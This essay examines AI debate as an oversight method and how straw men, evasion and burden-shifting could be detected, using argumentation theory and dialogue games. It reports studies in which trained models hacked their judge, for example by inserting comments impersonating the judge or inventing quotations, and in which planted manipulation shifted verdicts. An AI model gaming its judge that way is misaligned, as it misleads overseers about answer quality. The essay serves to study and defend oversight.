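# Detecting straw men, evasion and burden-shifting in AI debate

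## AI debate as oversight, and the three moves at issue

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue against each other over the answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the argument and decides which side is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a training method. Each verdict rewards the winner, so over many debates the systems come to favour whatever kind of argument wins. If a debater can win by misstating its opponent's position, dodging questions or shifting the burden of proof onto the other side, training will teach those habits. Argumentation theory treats all three as breaches of rules for discussion, so a person or a program might be able to detect them.

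### Why a weaker judge might be enough

Developers commonly train language models by having people score their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they can't, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out, training teaches a model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. Debate adds a second system that is rewarded for finding the first one's mistakes, so the judge only has to recognise a flaw once it is pointed out, instead of finding it in a long answer. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they add that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

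Their example of counting primes shows how little the judge may need to do. Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below a million, and the judge can only add, subtract and test whether one number is prime. Alice answers 78,498, and says that 41,538 of them are below 500,000. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, so Bob picks a half to dispute, and Alice splits it in the same way. After about twenty splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks. Alice wins if all her counts are correct, but if her total is wrong, Bob can win by picking a half with a wrong count each time. The debate stays short because it follows only one line of objection to its end.

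Let H be a quick procedure that returns yes or no for a question q. A judge working alone computes H(q). With one adviser, the answer is yes if ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some statement x makes the judge accept. With an opponent as well, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that Alice has a statement x that survives every reply y that Bob could make. If the number of alternating turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, and it is fairly loose for present purposes because the formula assumes that H makes no mistakes, while a human judge can take a misquotation for a refutation.

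### How a verdict becomes a reward

In the original game, which is zero-sum, both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to some limit, and the judge picks a winner.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this with recent language models. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the reward. Here the judge is a smaller model that never changes during training, and it votes eight times on each debate. If six votes go to Alice, who proposed the solution, her reward is 0.75 and Bob, who attacked it, gets 0.25. The training algorithm then adjusts the single model that plays both parts, so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent.

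The team used mathematics problems with known answers but kept the answers out of the reward, so they could check how often the judge's verdicts were correct. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers quickly fell. Among other tricks, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. Winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right is called judge hacking. With Bob, accuracy peaked at about 75 per cent, against 73 without him, and, more usefully, stayed near the peak. An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), had already reported that debate training made judges more accurate. The 2026 result is better evidence that an opponent helps prevent judge hacking, though the method needed a cap on the length of Bob's critiques, and critics trained this way learn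 habits ranging from nitpicking to inventing quotations.

### Two formats and a baseline

In one common format, two debaters defend opposing answers. Michael and colleagues ran it with people in all the roles. Both debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not. One argued for the correct answer to a question about the story, and the other argued for a wrong answer. In the other common format, a proposer offers a solution and a critic assesses it. Kenton's Alice and Bob work this way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses the same format, except that the critic may agree with the proposer.

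The debate format affects who bears the burden of proof. Two debaters with opposed answers each have a standpoint, a position that the other side can ask them to defend. A critic who has only expressed doubt may not have one.

Experimenters test whether having an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI or person argues for an answer and nobody argues back. The judge may ask the consultant questions. Michael and colleagues, who introduced this baseline, made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Their judges reached the correct answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

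Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, since a consultant who must argue for a falsehood half the time is bound to mislead the judge sometimes. Open consultancy is fairer because the model defends the answer it would have given anyway. A judge who answers without help is a tougher baseline. In the 2024 experiments, debate beat the unaided judge on tasks where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. On the other tasks the results were mixed, with little or no benefit for the judges that best fitted the weak-judge setting.

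In newer evidence, debate helped human judges but had mixed results with AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements on unfamiliar technical subjects, before and after reading a debate. By design, about half of them started with a mistaken belief. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy produced no gain. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though that drop could be due to chance (p = .068). The human result is encouraging, but people were still wrong more than two times in five after reading a debate, so bad arguments could still be deciding many debates.

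### A proof, a misquotation and two awkward questions

This invented exchange contains all three moves. Alice claims that n³ − 4n is divisible by 48 for every even number n, and offers a proof. (The claim is true. If n = 2k, the expression equals 8(k − 1)k(k + 1). By a lemma, the product of three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 6, so the expression is divisible by 48.) Bob replies that Alice is wrong to claim this for every n, because the expression equals 15 when n = 3. The judge asks Bob which step of the proof fails, and Bob answers that Alice has not shown that the steps are right. Bob then asks Alice whether the proof relies on the lemma about consecutive numbers. Alice answers that she has tested the formula on every even number up to a thousand.

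Bob's counterexample is a **straw man**, an attack on a position the opponent did not take, presented as if it were the opponent's own. His arithmetic is correct, but he dropped the word "even" from Alice's claim. An observer can catch this without any mathematics by comparing what Alice claimed with what Bob refuted. Real cases are seldom this easy, because a debater may paraphrase the claim instead of dropping a word, and the observer must then decide whether the paraphrase is fair.

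Alice's remark about testing the formula is **evasion**, which means failing to answer a question or challenge that the rules oblige the party to answer. The remark is on topic and even mildly reassuring, but it doesn't answer the question. If Alice had simply said yes, Bob could have demanded a proof of the lemma. An observer who sees that the question is still open must also decide whether Alice was obliged to answer it. Competitive human debate penalises a debater who leaves any of the opponent's arguments unanswered, whereas Irving and colleagues want it to be enough to expose a flaw in one of them. A silence that would be penalised in a student tournament could therefore be good play in an AI debate.

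Bob's remaining reply, that Alice has not shown the steps to be right, may be legitimate, or it may be **burden-shifting**, which means demanding that the opponent prove or disprove what one is obliged to defend oneself. The burden of proof is the duty to defend a standpoint when challenged, or else lose the point. If Bob has only said that he is unconvinced, Alice owes the proof and he is entitled to ask for it. But if he has asserted that the proof contains an error, he must defend that claim himself, and his reply shifts the burden to Alice. Because the words are the same in both cases, detecting burden-shifting requires a rule about who must prove what and a record of what each side has asserted so far.

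Debate protocols differ on that rule, even within one project. For their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues wrote two alternative sets of instructions for Bob. Under the first, he had to confirm Alice's solution if he found no material flaw. Under the second, he was not to suggest that the solution was correct, and if he found no error, he had to direct the judge to the part that most deserved attention. If Bob found nothing wrong but said that Alice had not shown the steps to be right, he would violate the first set and come close to following the second.

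A rule that whoever alleges an error must always locate it would also fail. A counterexample, here an even n at which the formula fails, would show that the proof is wrong without showing which step is wrong. And in an obfuscated argument, which is long and known to be wrong somewhere, neither debater can point to the faulty step.

Argumentation theory offers a candidate for the missing rule. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Labrie (2021) treat fallacies as violations of the rules for critical discussion, which in their practical form are a code of ten. Misrepresenting the other party's standpoint breaks one of these rules, and evading or shifting the burden of proof breaks another.

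### Breaking a rule, getting caught and winning anyway

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a debate protocol as rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. Given such rules, we can ask whether a suspect move breaks one, whether an observer notices, and whether the move changes the verdict. An experiment can answer one of these questions without answering the others.

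A broken rule doesn't necessarily mean the protocol has failed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that shares its title with the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that only Alice's first answer is used in deployment, while Bob's role is to keep the reward accurate. They would still regard the protocol as working correctly if Bob lied, as long as Alice's answers were right. However, they list Bob's surface-level attempts to sway the judge as perhaps the most pressing limitation of their work.

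The observer who notices these moves might be the judge, the opponent, a human annotator or a separate program. Irving and colleagues gave the job to the opponent, with the judge expected to punish misleading behaviour once the opponent has exposed it. Researchers who test observers mostly report F1 scores and inter-annotator agreement. F1 scores a detector from 0 to 1 by taking the harmonic mean of the share of flagged cases that are real and the share of real cases that it flags. Macro-F1 averages this score over classes, and Elasky and colleagues prefer it to plain accuracy because a judge who always gives the same verdict cannot do well on it. Inter-annotator agreement measures how often people who label the same passages separately choose the same label, usually with a correction for matches that occur by chance. Where agreement is low, nobody can say with much confidence what a detector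 should have found.

Testing whether a move changes the verdict requires running the same debate with and without it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did this with debates about detective stories, planting several kinds of manipulation, including straw men. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side. Asked afterwards, 30 per cent of participants could identify that side and 11 per cent could identify the kind of manipulation. The 8.6-point shift pools fallacies with jargon, length and the placement of information, so it doesn't isolate the effect of straw men. It does show that verdicts can shift even when few participants detect the manipulation.

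Judges also reach wrong verdicts when neither debater has cheated. Michael and colleagues traced 46 per cent of the judges' errors in their human debates to the honest debater missing an important argument or piece of evidence, which even a perfect detector of straw men would not have supplied.

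## The pragma-dialectical rules for a critical discussion

The ten rules for a critical discussion come from pragma-dialectics, a theory of argumentation that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst began to develop in the Netherlands in the 1970s. A critical discussion is an ideal exchange in which two people settle a disagreement on its merits by testing the disputed opinion against criticism. Any move by either party that breaks one of the rules is a fallacy, because it hinders the settlement.

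Older textbooks' definition of a fallacy, an argument that seems valid but isn't, fits straw men and evasion badly. A straw man need not be an argument, as Tindale (1996) notes in *Fallacies in Transition*, and a debater who dodges a question may not have argued for anything. A program that checked only Bob's arithmetic in the exchange about n³ − 4n would have missed his straw man.

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst offer the critical discussion as a standard for judging arguments, not as a description of how people really argue. An analyst treats a real exchange as if it were a critical discussion and looks for where it falls short. Tindale points out that the rules apply only where the exchange aims at resolving a dispute, a restriction that van Eemeren and Grootendorst accept. This would seem to exclude AI debaters, who aim to win, but the judge wants the dispute resolved, and whoever designs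 the protocol can impose the rules on the debaters for the judge's sake.

### Four stages, ten rules

A critical discussion has four stages. In the confrontation stage, the parties find out what they disagree about. In the opening stage, they decide who will defend what, and which facts and procedures they both accept. In the argumentation stage, one party, the protagonist, defends a standpoint against the doubts and criticisms of the other, the antagonist. In the concluding stage, they determine whether the defence has succeeded. In AI debate, the protocol fixes much of the opening stage in advance, and the judge takes over the concluding stage.

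Van Eemeren and Garssen (2023), in *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited*, give the latest wording of the ten rules. Shortened, they come to this:

1. Freedom rule: neither party may stop the other from advancing a standpoint or doubting one.
2. Obligation-to-defend rule, also known as the burden-of-proof rule: whoever advances a standpoint must defend it on request.
3. Standpoint rule: an attack must concern a standpoint that the other party really advanced.
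4. Relevance rule: a party must defend a standpoint with argumentation, and with argumentation that bears on it.
5. Unexpressed premise rule: nobody may foist an unstated premise on the other party or disown one of their own.
6. Starting point rule: nobody may pretend that something was agreed when it wasn't, or deny an agreement that exists.
7. Validity rule: reasoning that a party spells out in full must be logically valid.
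8. Argument scheme rule: other reasoning must use a suitable pattern, such as an appeal to authority, and use it correctly.
9. Concluding rule: a party whose defence fails must drop the standpoint, and a party who meets a conclusive defence must drop the doubt.
10. Language use rule: nobody may be unclear or confusingly ambiguous, or deliberately misread the other party.

Shifting or evading the burden of proof breaks rule 2, and a straw man breaks rule 3. A debater who distorts an opponent's unstated premise may instead break rule 5, and one who distorts an opponent's wording may break rule 10, without misrepresenting the standpoint itself.

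### Who must defend what, and until when

A party acquires a burden of proof by advancing a standpoint. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2001), in *Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof*, add that a reason becomes a smaller standpoint, with its own burden, once the other side challenges it. Statements that both sides accept as starting points carry no burden, and neither do critical questions, however serious. The burden lasts until the party withdraws the standpoint or completes its defence, which requires answering every relevant critical question.

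By this standard Alice still owed Bob an answer about the lemma, since his question was relevant to her proof.

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser let the antagonist decide whether the answers are thorough enough to complete a defence. This is a problem in AI debate, where the game is zero-sum and Bob loses if he accepts Alice's answers. The protocol must therefore let the judge decide when Alice has done enough, or limit the number of questions. Two exemptions in the theory give her a little protection. She need not repeat a defence that has already succeeded against the same opponent from the same starting points, and she need not argue with someone who will not commit to anything or follow any rules.

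Rescher and Walton would relieve her of the burden of proof sooner. They hold that it passes to the opponent once a party has offered a prima facie argument, which is one that is good enough until somebody answers it. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser say that only the initiative shifts, so Bob now has to ask pertinent questions but doesn't have to prove anything.

A party who challenges a standpoint has something to prove only if the dispute is mixed, meaning that the two parties have taken contrary standpoints and each must defend their own. In a non-mixed dispute, one party has a standpoint and the other merely doubts it. A debate between two opposed answers is therefore mixed from the start, while a debate between a proposer and a critic becomes mixed only when the critic asserts that the solution is wrong.

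It is less clear who should go first in a mixed dispute. The nineteenth-century rhetorician Richard Whately put the burden on whoever disputes a presumption, a view that stands until someone overturns it. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser object that people often disagree about what the existing view is. They would have the side whose standpoint is easier to defend go first, and compare this with civil law, which recognises that a negative fact is often harder to prove than a concrete incident. By this test, Bob should usually go first if he alleges an error, since pointing to one bad step takes less work than defending all of them. The test fails for an obfuscated argument, where Bob can't find the bad step. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser also concede that the principle works only if both parties agree to apply it.

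Either party can abuse the difference between doubt and denial. A protagonist may treat the antagonist's doubt as a denial and demand that the antagonist prove it. An antagonist may deny the standpoint and then, when challenged, claim only to have doubted it.

### Four ways out of defending a standpoint

Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2009), in *The Opening Stage*, describe four ways a protagonist can break rule 2. The bluntest is to shift the burden of proof. In one example, a speaker says that it is impossible to study molecular movement with spectroscopy. The listener asks why, and the speaker replies, "Well then, you prove that it is possible." The listener has only asked a question, but the speaker has attributed a standpoint to him, told him to defend it, and stopped defending the original claim. This can happen only in a non-mixed dispute, because in a mixed one the listener would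 have a standpoint to defend.

A protagonist can also evade the burden of proof by presenting the standpoint as self-evident ("That speaks for itself", "Everybody has to agree with that"). This puts pressure on the antagonist, who has to look stupid to go on doubting.

Personally guaranteeing the standpoint ("You can take it from me") has a similar effect, except that further doubt looks like an insult to the speaker's expertise or honesty. Textbooks group such guarantees with other abuses of authority, but Van Eemeren and Garssen assign them to different rules. A guarantee in place of a defence breaks rule 2, a defence that consists only of parading one's own qualities breaks rule 4, and citing an authority from the wrong field breaks rule 8. A detector with a single category for appeals to authority would group all three, though only the guarantee violates the burden of proof.

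The last way is to phrase the standpoint so that it is immune to criticism. Suppose somebody says that the French are hedonists. When the listener mentions Jean and Pierre, who are always complaining, the speaker replies that the French are nevertheless hedonists "by nature". Without a word such as "all" or "most", nobody can say how many counterexamples would refute the claim. The fair response to a counterexample is to withdraw the claim or narrow it, for instance to the typical Frenchman.

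Many of these moves come with stock phrases, and *The Opening Stage* lists dozens of them. A program could search for the phrases, but it would also flag innocent remarks. In one of the sound dialogues written for comparison, a customer asks why the florist's van is the best way to transport her bouquets, and the florist answers that he can guarantee they will stay nicer looking. He says "guarantee", but he also gives a reason. To tell the two cases apart, a detector has to check whether the speaker was asked for a defence and whether the reply contains one.

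### What an analyst must reconstruct before calling something a straw man

Applying Rule 3 requires looking beyond the attack itself. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, observes that what the attacker offers may contain nothing fallacious in itself, and the problem appears only when one compares the attacked version with a more accurate understanding of the original. Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, identify two elements of the straw man: misrepresenting an opponent's position and using that misrepresentation to refute it. A careless summary that leads to no attack would therefore not be a straw man.

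An analyst therefore begins with what the opponent actually put forward. Read literally, rule 3 covers only standpoints, but Younis notes in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (2026) that theorists also apply it to arguments, since a challenged reason becomes a standpoint of its own. This matters for AI debate, where much of the dispute is over single steps in an argument.

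The scope of the claim comes next, meaning whether it covers all cases or most, and under which conditions. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser describe exaggerating the scope as a way to give the protagonist a heavier burden than is justified. Bob did this to Alice by dropping the word "even".

The analyst must also work out the implicatures, which are what a speaker communicates without saying. Suppose Alice volunteers that she has checked the first four steps of a five-step proof. She suggests that she hasn't checked the fifth, and Bob may fairly attack her for that. If she says the same words because the judge asked about the first four steps, she no longer suggests anything about the fifth, and the same attack is a straw man. A program that compares sentences without their context would treat both cases alike.

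Younis reports a classification by the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey, who distinguish distorting an opponent's view from inventing one (the hollow man) and from picking out the weakest of several arguments (the weak man). A weak man can mislead even when every quotation in it is exact. To catch it, an analyst needs all the arguments the opponent gave for the point and has to judge which of them supported it most. A running record of what each side has asserted, known as a commitment store, would help to assemble these arguments, but someone would still have to judge their strength.

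### How ordinary people rated these moves

Between 1996 and 2008, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels tested indirectly whether people who had never heard of the rules would agree with them. The tests covered 24 kinds of fallacy, with replications in several countries. Participants read short invented dialogues, some with a fallacy and some without, and rated the last contribution from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable), with 4 as the neutral point.

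In the experiment on burden-shifting, 39 students rated 48 dialogues. Twelve contained a shifted burden, 24 contained one of two kinds of personal attack, and 12 contained no fallacy. The experiments on the other burden violations followed the same pattern with different fillers. None of them tested the straw man. The project covered only rules 1, 2, 8 and 9. In 2026, Younis published what appear to be the first reasonableness ratings for straw men on this scale. The table combines his result with those in *The Opening Stage*.

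| Move | Participants | Mean rating of the move | Mean rating of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the burden | 39 | 2.37 | 4.51 |
| Calling the standpoint self-evident | 32 | 3.04 | 4.68 |
| Guaranteeing it ("I guarantee you") | 154 | 3.29 | 5.18 |
| Guaranteeing it ("take it from me") | 154 | 2.77 | 5.14 |
| Phrasing it so that nothing can refute it | 38 | 2.93 | 4.76 |
| Straw man | 200 | about 4.08 | 4.75 |

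All the burden violations fall clearly on the unreasonable side. I would set the immunised standpoints aside, however, were it not that the

 other results point the same way. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels themselves called that experiment the most dubious of the series, because the students had guessed its purpose. Two of them rewrote the stereotypes on their own initiative, turning the hedonistic French into the stingy Dutch.

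Van Eemeren and Garssen also list ratings for mixed disputes, which are closer to a debate between two opposed answers. In these disputes, evading the burden of proof scored 2.72, against 5.68 for sound moves. People rated evasion more leniently, at about 3.5, when the standpoint had a presumption in its favour.

Participants might have been marking speakers down only for rudeness, since a speaker who answers "you prove it" is also refusing a request. To check this, the team asked some of them to explain their ratings. Of the 20 students who did this for the burden-shifting dialogues, about three quarters identified the problem more or less accurately, and hardly any mentioned rudeness.

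That figure fell sharply for the subtler moves. Barely a third could state the rule when the speaker called the standpoint self-evident, and nobody could when the speaker guaranteed it, although most of the comments that the team could interpret identified the fault in the particular case. The team concluded that people had got the rule from phrases such as "Can you explain that?" A judge who spots the fault in "you prove it" may therefore miss the same move when it is worded more politely.

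The straw man result is weaker. Younis showed 200 people six conversations about which of two charities to support. In every version, the second speaker gave the same argument for the other charity, after restating the first speaker's position accurately, misrepresenting it, or not restating it. Misrepresentation lowered the rating by 0.67 points, to roughly neutral, whereas the burden violations lowered ratings by between 1.6 and 2.4 points. The designs differ too much to compare these figures directly, because Younis's participants were rating a reply that also contained an intact argument.

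People could see the distortion when asked about it directly. In a pre-test, Younis asked 81 other people how accurately the second speaker had represented the first. They rated the misrepresentations 2.54 out of 7 and the accurate versions 4.88. Asking a judge how accurately a debater represented the opponent may work better than asking which debater was more reasonable.

These averages aren't error rates, so we can't work out from a mean of 2.37 how many people would have flagged a shifted burden, or how many sound replies they would have flagged by mistake. People's ratings of an argument can also fail to match whether they recognise the fallacy in it. Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024) found this in *Fallacies and biases*, using a rating task and interviews to study straw men in political arguments.

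### Strategic manoeuvring and hidden fallaciousness

People consistently reject clear fallacies, yet fallacies often succeed. To explain this, van Eemeren and Houtlosser start from the fact that arguers want to win as well as to seem reasonable. They call the attempt to do both strategic manoeuvring, which is legitimate in itself. For example, Alice may limit her claim to what she can prove, and Bob may avoid any burden of proof by saying that he takes no position and only wants to hear her reasons. Such manoeuvring becomes a fallacy when it breaks a rule of critical discussion.

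A sound manoeuvre and its fallacious version often look the same, as with Bob's reply that Alice had not shown her steps to be right. Van Eemeren and Garssen add that listeners tend to presume that a speaker who offers reasons is being reasonable. They call it hidden fallaciousness when an arguer exploits this presumption by making a fallacy resemble its legitimate counterpart.

They and their colleagues tested three disguises. In two experiments, people found a personal attack substantially less unreasonable when it looked like a reply to someone posing as an expert. They were also more inclined to accept a threat that could pass for well-meant advice. The third disguise hid the argument that a factual claim must be false because its consequences would be unwelcome. People objected less to this argument when the claim contained an ambiguous phrase such as "should be regarded as", so that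 it could also be read as a recommendation.

These experiments support the idea that disguise protects a fallacy, but they measured how reasonable people found the moves, not whether people recognised them. They also left out burden-shifting and straw men. The nearest evidence on straw men comes from *What makes a straw man acceptable?* (Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald, 2019), which varied their wording. People found straw men more acceptable when they distorted the speaker's argument rather than the standpoint, and when they echoed something the speaker had said explicitly rather than implied. That is discouraging for AI debate, where a critic has many arguments to distort and can reuse the proposer's exact words.

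### Agreement, truth and the need for judgement

A debate protocol is meant to get true answers to the judge, and pragma-dialectics may be the wrong tool for that. In *Pragma-Dialectics and the Function of Argumentation* (2006), Lumer objects that van Eemeren and Grootendorst make ending disagreement their goal, whether or not the parties end up believing something true. Borrowing a caricature from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, he argues that if agreement were all that mattered, the best method might be to have a mediator find out which party gives in more easily and focus on persuading that one. Galileo was right to disagree with people who could not or would not follow him.

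Van Eemeren and Houtlosser had answered an earlier form of this objection in 2001. They wrote that people also argue about policies and morals, so a theory based on truth would cover only some of the purposes of argumentation. The rules also require the parties to reach agreement through relevant reasons and valid logic, which would rule out Goldman's mediator. Lumer grants that the rules contain such requirements, but considers them inconsistent with the stated goal and recommends aiming at justified agreement instead.

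For AI debate, I think Lumer is right about the goal

, and a small example supports him. Suppose Alice and Bob both accept a false lemma at the outset. Under rule 6 Bob may not simply deny it later, so Alice can complete her proof without either of them breaking a rule. The judge then gets a wrong answer even though the debate contained no fallacies. The objection does not make straw men any more acceptable, however. Even if the goal is justified agreement, refuting a claim that nobody made gives no reason to abandon the claim Alice did make.

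Richardson and Atkin (2006), in *'You're Being Unreasonable'*, raise a more practical difficulty, which is that applying the rules requires judgment. In their example, Ludwig says that the river through Cambridge is the Cam and cites his father, who studied there. Bert asks whether the father studied the science of rivers, and Ludwig rightly calls the question unreasonable. But when Ludwig cites his father on marijuana and memory loss, Bert is entitled to ask what the father knows about drugs. Rule 8 covers both conversations but doesn't specify how much expertise each claim requires.

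Their solution is to apply the rules on two levels. Both parties accept the general rules beforehand, then pause the main dispute during the discussion to agree on what the rules require in the case at hand. Van Eemeren and Garssen accept that the standards need adjusting to the setting. For example, asking whether a witness is reliable is proper in a criminal trial but usually out of place in an academic debate.

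This works for people who want to reach a resolution. A debater trained to win gains by contesting every application of a rule, and each side discussion uses up turns. The protocol's designers would have to settle likely disputes in advance, such as whether a critic who alleges an error must locate it, and leave the rest to the judge, who is weaker than the debaters. Some rules will need less clarification than others, since it is easier to decide whether a debater gave any reason when asked for one than whether the reason was relevant.

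Walton, as Tindale describes his position, does not count every broken rule as a fallacy. He calls some violations blunders because they are lapses rather than systematic or clever deceptions. On that view, Bob's omission of the word "even" might be only a blunder. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's broader definition of a fallacy is more convenient for checking AI debaters, because it does not require anyone to establish what a language model intended, and the omission can mislead the judge whether or not it was deliberate.

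## Formal dialogue games that track commitments and burdens

Dialogue games formalize the rules of discussion so that a computer can check them. Each party has a list of permitted moves, and a commitment store records what each has asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. Fallacies are treated as illegal moves. The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed this approach in 1970, after a scathing review of how logic textbooks dealt with fallacies. Many such games followed, and Prakken (2006) put the main ones into a common notation in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*.

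### Moves, stores and winners

In a persuasion dialogue, a proponent makes a claim and an opponent doubts it. The protocol lists the legal moves at each point, the effect rules state how each move changes the commitment stores, and the outcome rules determine the winner. Most games have some version of six moves, shown here with p for any statement and S for a set of reasons.

| Move | Meaning | Effect on the speaker's store | Usual replies |
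|---|---|---|---|
| claim p | p is the case | adds p | why p, claim not-p, concede p |
| why p | give me a reason for p | none | p since S, retract p |
| p since S | p, because of S | adds S (some games also add p, or "if S then p") | challenge or concede any reason in S |
| concede p | I accept p | adds p | none |
| retract p | I don't, or no longer, hold p | removes p | none |
| question p | do you hold p? | none | claim p, claim not-p, retract p |

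A commitment store records what a party has said publicly, even if the party doesn't believe it. Prakken gives the example of a defendant who maintains his innocence while knowing he is guilty. Commitment stores are convenient for checking language models because the checker doesn't need to find out what a model believes. One family of games, from Toulouse and Liverpool, does depend on beliefs, because a party may claim only what it can support from its own knowledge base. A checker with only a transcript could not enforce that rule.

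In 1995 Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe added a distinction between assertions and concessions. In their game, a party bears the burden of proof only for its assertions. If Bob concedes a lemma for the sake of argument, Alice may build on it, but she can't demand that he prove it. On each turn, a party must also answer every challenge and argument from the previous turn, and must concede or challenge each premise of those arguments, including unstated ones.

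In an earlier game by Mackenzie, whatever one party claims also goes into the other's commitment store and stays there until the other party challenges it. Bob could therefore say "so you claim this for every n", and that straw man would stay in Alice's store unless she challenged it.

In Walton and Krabbe's games, the proponent wins if the opponent concedes the claim, and the opponent wins if the proponent retracts it. Debaters trained in a zero-sum game have no reason to concede or retract. Prakken's framework suits them better because it shows who is winning after every move. Each reply either attacks an earlier move or surrenders to it. Leaving surrenders aside, a move is "in" if every attack on it is "out", and out otherwise, so a move that nobody has attacked is in. The proponent is ahead whenever the opening claim is in.

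### The exchange about n³ − 4n, move by move

In the exchange between Alice and Bob, E is Alice's claim that n³ − 4n is divisible by 48 for every even n, and N is the same claim for every whole number n. S is the steps of her proof, C is the fact that the expression equals 15 when n = 3, and X is the statement that a step of the proof fails. L is the statement that the proof relies on the lemma about consecutive numbers, and T is the statement that Alice has tested every even number up to a thousand.

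| | What happens | Move | Change to the stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice states her claim | claim E | Alice: add E |
| 2 | Bob asks for a proof | why E | none |
| 3 | Alice gives the steps | E since S | Alice: add S |
| 4 | Bob says she is wrong to claim it for every n | not-N since C | Bob: add not-N and C |
| 5 | The judge asks Bob which step fails | why X | none |
| 6 | Bob says Alice has not shown that the steps are right | why S | none |
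| 7 | Bob asks whether the proof relies on the lemma | question L | none |
| 8 | Alice says she has tested the formula | claim T | Alice: add T |

Move 2 is an addition to the original exchange, since Alice is not allowed to give reasons until someone asks for them. Move 5 stretches the rules, because these games have two players and no judge who asks questions.

Bob is ahead at the end of the table. Nobody has answered his demand in move 6, so it is in. Alice's proof is therefore out, so "why E" is in and her claim is out. The straw man does not add to Bob's lead because Alice never claimed N, so move 4 is not a legal reply to anything she said. If she now defends the steps and Bob has no answer, she regains the lead.

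### Three tests on a transcript

Designers of these games mostly wanted to rule out bad moves in advance, but the same rules can also be used to check a finished transcript for them.

To test for a **straw man**, a checker searches Alice's store for the statement that Bob attributes to her and attacks. If it isn't there, the checker determines whether the statements in her store imply it. N is not in Alice's store and E doesn't imply it, so Bob fails the test. If he had attacked her claim for n = 10, he would have passed, because E covers that case.

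Walton (2014), in *The Straw Man Fallacy*, formalised a test for straw men. He described three kinds of inference engine that search an arguer's commitment store for the statement an attacker attributes to the arguer. An accusation of straw man is fair only if that statement is missing. Walton specified how the engines should work but did not program them.

Debaters are free to say things their opponents never said, so finding that an opponent never made a statement isn't enough to show a straw man. *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments* (Walton and Macagno, 2019) defines a straw man by three requirements: the attacker attributes a position to the opponent, the opponent's real position is different, and the attacker criticises the attributed position as though the opponent held it. In its textbook example, a citizen wants to ban beer and wine advertisements from radio and television because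 they encourage teenagers to drink. An industry representative replies that you can't get people to give up drinking. The citizen never proposed that people should give up drinking, but the representative doesn't say outright that she did. A checker has to infer the attribution from his use of the remark as a refutation.

To detect **evasion**, the checker looks at what follows each "why" and each question. A "why" calls for a reason or a retraction, and a question calls for a yes, a no, or a statement that the party takes no position. Alice's remark about testing the formula is none of these, so Bob's question about the lemma remains open.

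Dialogue games differ in how long a party may wait to reply. Walton and Krabbe require an answer in the next turn. Prakken lets a party postpone a reply, sometimes indefinitely, because another line of argument may make it irrelevant. Strictly speaking, he says, a party's only obligation is to make a legal move when its turn comes. Without a deadline in the protocol, a checker would flag some legitimate play. It would also miss a debater who answers every question with "I take no position", because that reply is legal.

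For **burden-shifting**, the checker looks for a "why" question answered with a counter-demand instead of a reason or a retraction. Bob's reply to the judge has this form, but it isn't a violation, because his commitment store contains C and not-N but not X. He never said that a step fails, so the judge assumed too much and Bob was entitled to ask about the steps. If he had claimed X earlier, the same reply would be burden-shifting.

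A checker must also allow for protocols that let the burden of proof shift. In Prakken's framework, a party can delay losing by challenging every premise, then every reason for that premise, and so on. One remedy he explored is to let a third party reverse the burden after a challenge, so that the challenger has to argue against the claim. A judge in an AI debate could have the same power, and after such a ruling the claim's defender could legitimately demand an argument from the challenger.

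The game in *Risk Agoras* (McBurney and Parsons, 2000) places more of a burden on doubters. It is designed for debates about whether a chemical causes cancer, and each claim carries a degree of confidence, for instance on a scale from "certain" down to "open". Anyone may contest a claim, but if another participant queries the objection, the objector must immediately propose a different degree of confidence or assert the opposite more strongly. Under that rule, Bob could not keep saying that Alice had shown nothing without committing himself to some view of her claim.

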